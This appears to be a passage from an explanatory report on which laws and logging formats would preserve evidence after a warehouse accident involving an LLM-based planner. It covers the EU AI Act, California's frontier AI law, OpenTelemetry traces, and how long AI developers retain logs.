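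Neither rule requires a vehicle to record messages from vehicles of other makes, and national law largely determines who may read the data. The one-second accuracy would be too coarse for the warehouse. Other forms of transport record more. TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification*, a British review of recording practice, reports that air, marine and rail rules require continuous recording.

### Reports by developers of the largest models

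If the planner is built on a large language model, the model's developer may have duties too. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under Article 55 of the AI Act, separately from Article 73. Ezell and colleagues describe a draft code of practice under which developers would report a root cause analysis and as much of the chain of events as they could reconstruct, which would be little if they had kept few logs.

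California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. Developers that redact the safety documents they publish must keep the full versions for five years. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, starting in 2027.

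These state laws focus on catastrophic risks from the models themselves. They would probably not cover an incident in which a planner sends two machines into one zone because of an incorrect occupancy report. California's law also does not require developers to keep logs of what customers' agents did.

| Rule | What someone must keep or report | Does it cover messages between suppliers' agents? | Who may see it |
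|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Event logs, for at least six months | Not specifically | The company holding them; authorities on request |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Not specifically | National authorities, which notify the Commission |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety software versions for five years; some safety decisions for one | Possibly, if the machines form one assembly | National authorities on request |
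| UN Regulation No. 157 | Changes of control, emergencies and collisions | No | Depends on national law |
| California's law | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | No | State authorities |

### How the worker could see the evidence

None of the rules in the table gives the injured worker a right to the logs. The Machinery Regulation even limits the use of the retained data to showing an authority that the machine complies.

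Her best route may be the Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order a manufacturer she is suing to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts will have to decide how to treat a manufacturer that has nothing to disclose because it kept no records, and treating it leniently would reward manufacturers for poor logging.

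She can also use the General Data Protection Regulation to request her personal data, including her badge signals and the camera images that show her. These records could establish when she entered the zone. The regulation would not entitle her to the planner's orders to the cart unless they contained data about her.

### What developers say about their agents

Less is known about what companies log than about what the law requires. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and tools for automating office work. The researchers collected public information up to the end of 2025 and invited the developers to correct it.

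The Index found that 12 of the 30 agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. Public documents for many of the agents sold to businesses did not make clear whether customers could inspect a record of each run. The Index measures disclosure, so an agent with poor public documentation may still keep detailed logs. It selected agents for their prominence, so its results may not apply to warehouse software.

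Other sources do not fill this gap. Ezell and colleagues explain that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which rarely include activity logs or system details. The scanner that produced Nian and colleagues' 617 security findings examined code and did not measure what the projects logged.

### Common formats for agent logs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common format for recording what software does. Each operation produces a "span", an entry with its start time, end time and the identifier of the operation that triggered it. Linked spans form a trace, which can follow a task from one agent to another, much as a delegation chain does.

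The project's conventions for AI agents define spans for running an agent, calling a model and using a tool. These include fields for the agent's name, the model and the amount of text processed. By default, they leave out the instructions, the model's inputs and outputs, and the details of tool calls, because these may be sensitive or very long. Engineers can choose to record this content, or store it elsewhere and link to it.

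If the planner used a tool called "move_cart", a default trace could show that the call began at 10:42:07 and succeeded, but not which zone the planner chose. In the TraceElephant experiments, a model found the responsible step less often when the agents' inputs were missing.

A trace can continue from one supplier's software to another's if both pass on its identifier. If one of them drops the identifier, investigators have two separate traces and must match them by time or content. The format also does not make a trace tamper-evident. A checker that never ran would leave no span (the record of a single operation) in the trace.

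A draft on agent audit trails submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, proposes linking log entries with hashes to address tampering. The draft has no official status as a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed or replaced.

The existence of these formats does not show that operators use them. Several monitoring companies support OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents, so operators can produce these traces, but that support does not show how many do or how many turn on content recording. IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, is voluntary, so its publication does not show how many companies follow it either.

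### What AI companies keep

If a company rents its language model, the model's developer may keep a copy of everything the planner received and produced only briefly. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default, according to its documentation for business developers, and Ezell and colleagues reported the same period for Anthropic. Customers with a zero-retention agreement may have no copy to request.

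Consumer accounts can follow different rules. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep conversations for up to five years for consumers who allowed it to use their chats for training, and that its 30-day period would still apply to those who refused. The policy does not cover business customers, so it would not help in the warehouse case.

Thirty days is much shorter than the six months the AI Act requires, and a claim may come years after the injury. The planner's maker would therefore have to save the inputs and outputs itself. Developers' monitoring could not replace these records, because it is designed to detect misuse or dangerous behaviour, and an ordinary order to move a cart would not raise an alert.

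Courts can stop routine deletion once a dispute begins. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation lasted until September. The worker's lawyer could seek a similar order, but it could not preserve anything the companies had already erased.

### The warehouse accident under the law and the tools

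Suppose the accident happens in late 2027, with machines sold after the Machinery Regulation's start date, and that the planner and checker use OpenTelemetry with its default settings. The table shows which facts would probably survive:

| Fact | Would the law require someone to keep it? | Would the default trace contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the cart's safety software | Yes, if uploaded after sale | No |
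| The cart's finding that the zone was empty | Only if its safety system counts as self-evolving | No |
| Time of the planner's order to the cart | Not clearly | Yes |
| Zone named in the order | Not clearly | No |
| Whether the checker reviewed the plan | Only if it counts as a self-evolving safety system | A span if it ran, without the content |
| When the badge signal reached the planner | Not clearly | No |
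| Who marked the delivery urgent, and why | No | No |
| Difference between the machines' clocks | No | No |

Ordinary business records might fill some of these gaps. The order system may show which manager marked the delivery urgent, though probably not why. The cart's controller may have stored its wheel positions for maintenance, which would show whether it entered the zone. Investigators cannot count on either, because the companies designed those records for other purposes and can delete them on their own schedules.

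The facts most likely to be lost are those that connect one company's system to another's, because the law mainly requires each maker to document its own product and the default trace leaves out what the agents told each other. An operator can prevent much of this loss when it buys the machines by requiring every supplier to log the content and arrival time of each message, use shared identifiers, and keep the logs for at least as long as an injured person has to sue.
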